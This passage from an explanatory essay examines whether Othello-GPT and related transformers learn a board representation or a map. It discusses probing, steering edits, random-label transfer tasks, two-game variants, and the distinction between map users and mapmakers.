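| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network's score of zero may understate how well it represents the board. It predicts good players' moves, so it gives low probabilities to many legal moves. If a weak move has a probability of 1.2% after one opening and 0.8% after the other, the network fails the test even if it represents the same board both times.

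A second experiment doesn't have this problem. Vafa and colleagues let each network play whole games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both networks always played legally to the end. When 10% of moves were replaced, the network trained on random games completed 97% of its games without an illegal move, and the network trained on championship games completed only 5%. The championship network seems to have learned from strategic games to follow familiar play more than to track the board. Probes also decode the board less accurately from this network, which fits this explanation.

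Random training games are not always better.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, so they could test for a map in the ordinary sense. The best network, trained on random routes, almost always chose a possible turn, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current junction with 99% accuracy. But the network passed the test for different routes to the same place in only half the cases. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street plan implied by its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and others would have needed flyovers. A network can therefore make legal moves, and a probe can identify its position accurately, even when the layout implied by those moves is incoherent.

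Othello-GPT passes the test that the taxi network failed, at least when trained on random games. This is good evidence that its predictions depend on one consistent board. We can infer little from this result about the form of that board, because a system with an accurate list of 64 facts would also treat two games alike once they reached the same position.

### Does the network keep only what it needs?

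Different boards can have the same legal moves. If a disc's colour makes no difference to which moves are legal now, representing it might do little to help a network trained only to predict the next move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined this by giving trained networks new tasks. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled the rest. A network that uses the full board should give the same label to games that reach the same board, and often different labels to games that don't.

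Learning Othello did not make a transformer more likely to base new answers on the board. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. All five types of network the researchers tested were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves.

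They also trained a Mamba network, which has a different design, to output the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They describe the network as recovering "enough of" the board to determine those moves.

Linear probes still read about 99% of squares correctly, whether or not those squares affect the next move. Rofin and colleagues explain how the two results could both be true. Part of the training signal rewards only what helps with the next prediction, and they found that this part produces the tendency to group boards by their legal moves. The network also learns about the other squares because a disc that is irrelevant now may matter for a later prediction, and because the network uses the same weights at every move, so a circuit that is useful at one point in the game also runs at points where it isn't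 needed.

Further training normally attaches the new task to the network's last layer. By that layer, Othello-GPT has mostly finished using the board and is preparing its scores for the next move, so a task learned there would naturally depend on which moves are legal. Attaching the task to the sixth layer might give a different result.

Some of the 2025 tasks were more spatial, such as deciding whether Black has more discs in the top half of the board than in the bottom half, or more discs than White on the edges. Networks that scored better with the random labels generally did better on these tasks. A stricter test of whether a network has a map would be to train it to count discs in some parts of the board and see whether it could count them in others.

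### One board for two games

Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on pairs of games to test whether one board representation can serve two sets of rules, as one map can serve walkers, drivers and surveyors.

In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Suppose I have a disc on C4, my opponent has discs on D4, E4 and F4, and I play G4. In ordinary Othello all three of my opponent's discs become mine, but in the variant only D4 and F4 do. The rule for which moves are legal is the same in both games.

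The second variant changes more of the rules. Players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the mover's own discs. The network therefore needs different rules for both updating the board and choosing moves.

For both pairs, Chawla and colleagues edited the board in one game with directions from probes trained on the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the game's own probes. The result for the second variant is more striking because the two games have different rules for legal moves, yet much the same board code works for both. This is some evidence that the code is a general record of the position rather than a by-product of one set of move rules. But a list of propositions can also be used with different move rules. "D4 is mine" is as useful for finding a disc's neighbours as for finding the end of a trapped line, provided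 that each game's rules contain the necessary facts about the layout.

A network trained on two games also has to identify which one is being played, since many openings are possible in both. The network represents the first pair of games with almost the same code, and the differences are concentrated on the squares whose states are most likely to differ between the games. The fourth layer's multilayer perceptron marks those squares, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes the information on. To test this circuit, the researchers used openings that were legal in both games and measured the probability the network gave to moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal only in Othello received 48% of that probability. Steering the circuit towards Othello raised their share to 68%, and steering it towards the variant lowered it to 1%.

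Chawla and colleagues conclude that this network tracks both boards while both games remain plausible. Its representation then contains information that a single ordinary board diagram can't express. For example, if the states of E4 and B6 both depend on which game is being played, either both squares have their Othello states or both have their variant states. A pair of maps, each labeled with the probability that it applies, could express this, and so could a language with "or".

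The network does not keep a second board that it would rarely use. Out of 20 million random games of the variant with removals, only about 19,500 would still be legal in Othello at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On sequences that are legal in both games, probes for the variant's board were only about 67% accurate, compared with about 99% for probes for the Othello board. Pushing the second layer towards the variant raised the accuracy of the variant probes to 77%, so the early layers seem to select one game, and the representation of the other board then weakens.

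### Reading a map crudely

The neuron studies describe how the network uses its board representation, and someone can use a good map badly. A tourist who has memorised "turn left at the red dot" is still using a map. On this view, Othello-GPT's use of hundreds of narrow rules to choose moves shows only that it uses its board representation in an unsophisticated way.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model in a way that supports part of this reply. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified state of the world. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple function cannot recover it from the raw input. The network need not be able to simulate the effects of actions. Good performance is not enough, since a program could predict tic-tac-toe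 boards perfectly from a lookup table without having any model of the game. By this definition, a network can have a learned model of the board even if the rules that use it are crude.

They call such models "map-type", but their definition doesn't require any spatial arrangement. Sixty-four facts in arbitrary order would satisfy it as long as a linear probe could decode them. The reply is therefore a better defense of the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model than of the claim that it has a map.

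Some crude rules for finding legal moves require a map, and others don't. Following the rule "Move left from F4 over opposing discs until you reach one of your own" requires knowing what is to the left of each square, which a map's arrangement supplies. The rule "F4 is legal if E4 and D4 are theirs and C4 is mine" can be followed using only a list of what is on each named square. The rules found so far in Othello-GPT are of the second kind.

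### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes the ability to use a map from the ability to make one. Two systems could store the same table of which of six places are connected, and search it in the same way to find routes. They would agree on every question about that network, including new ones. But if both then received reports about a different network, covering all 15 possible connections between the six places, one might build a new table while the other kept its old one. No test on the first network could have revealed this difference.

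Wu accepts that the edits to Othello-GPT show that it uses a board representation to make its predictions. The edits do not show that the trained network could infer another game's rules from examples, or keep a new representation after learning it. Othello-GPT works out a new position in every game, but it does so by filling in the same 64 squares. Chawla and colleagues' networks likewise choose between games they have already learned.

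This distinction also limits what we can conclude from the experiments with random labels. They test how a network learns something new, so a network could do poorly on them and still use the board well for its original task.

Wu's map user is still more map-like than Othello-GPT appears to be. Its table represents the connections between places, and one search procedure uses them to answer questions about any two places. Adding a connection to the table would change every route that could benefit from it. In Othello-GPT, researchers can change the represented disc on D4, and the model's predictions of legal moves change to match, but nobody has found an edit that would make D4 and E4 stop being neighbours. As far as the neuron studies show, that would require rewriting the rule for every line that passes through both squares.
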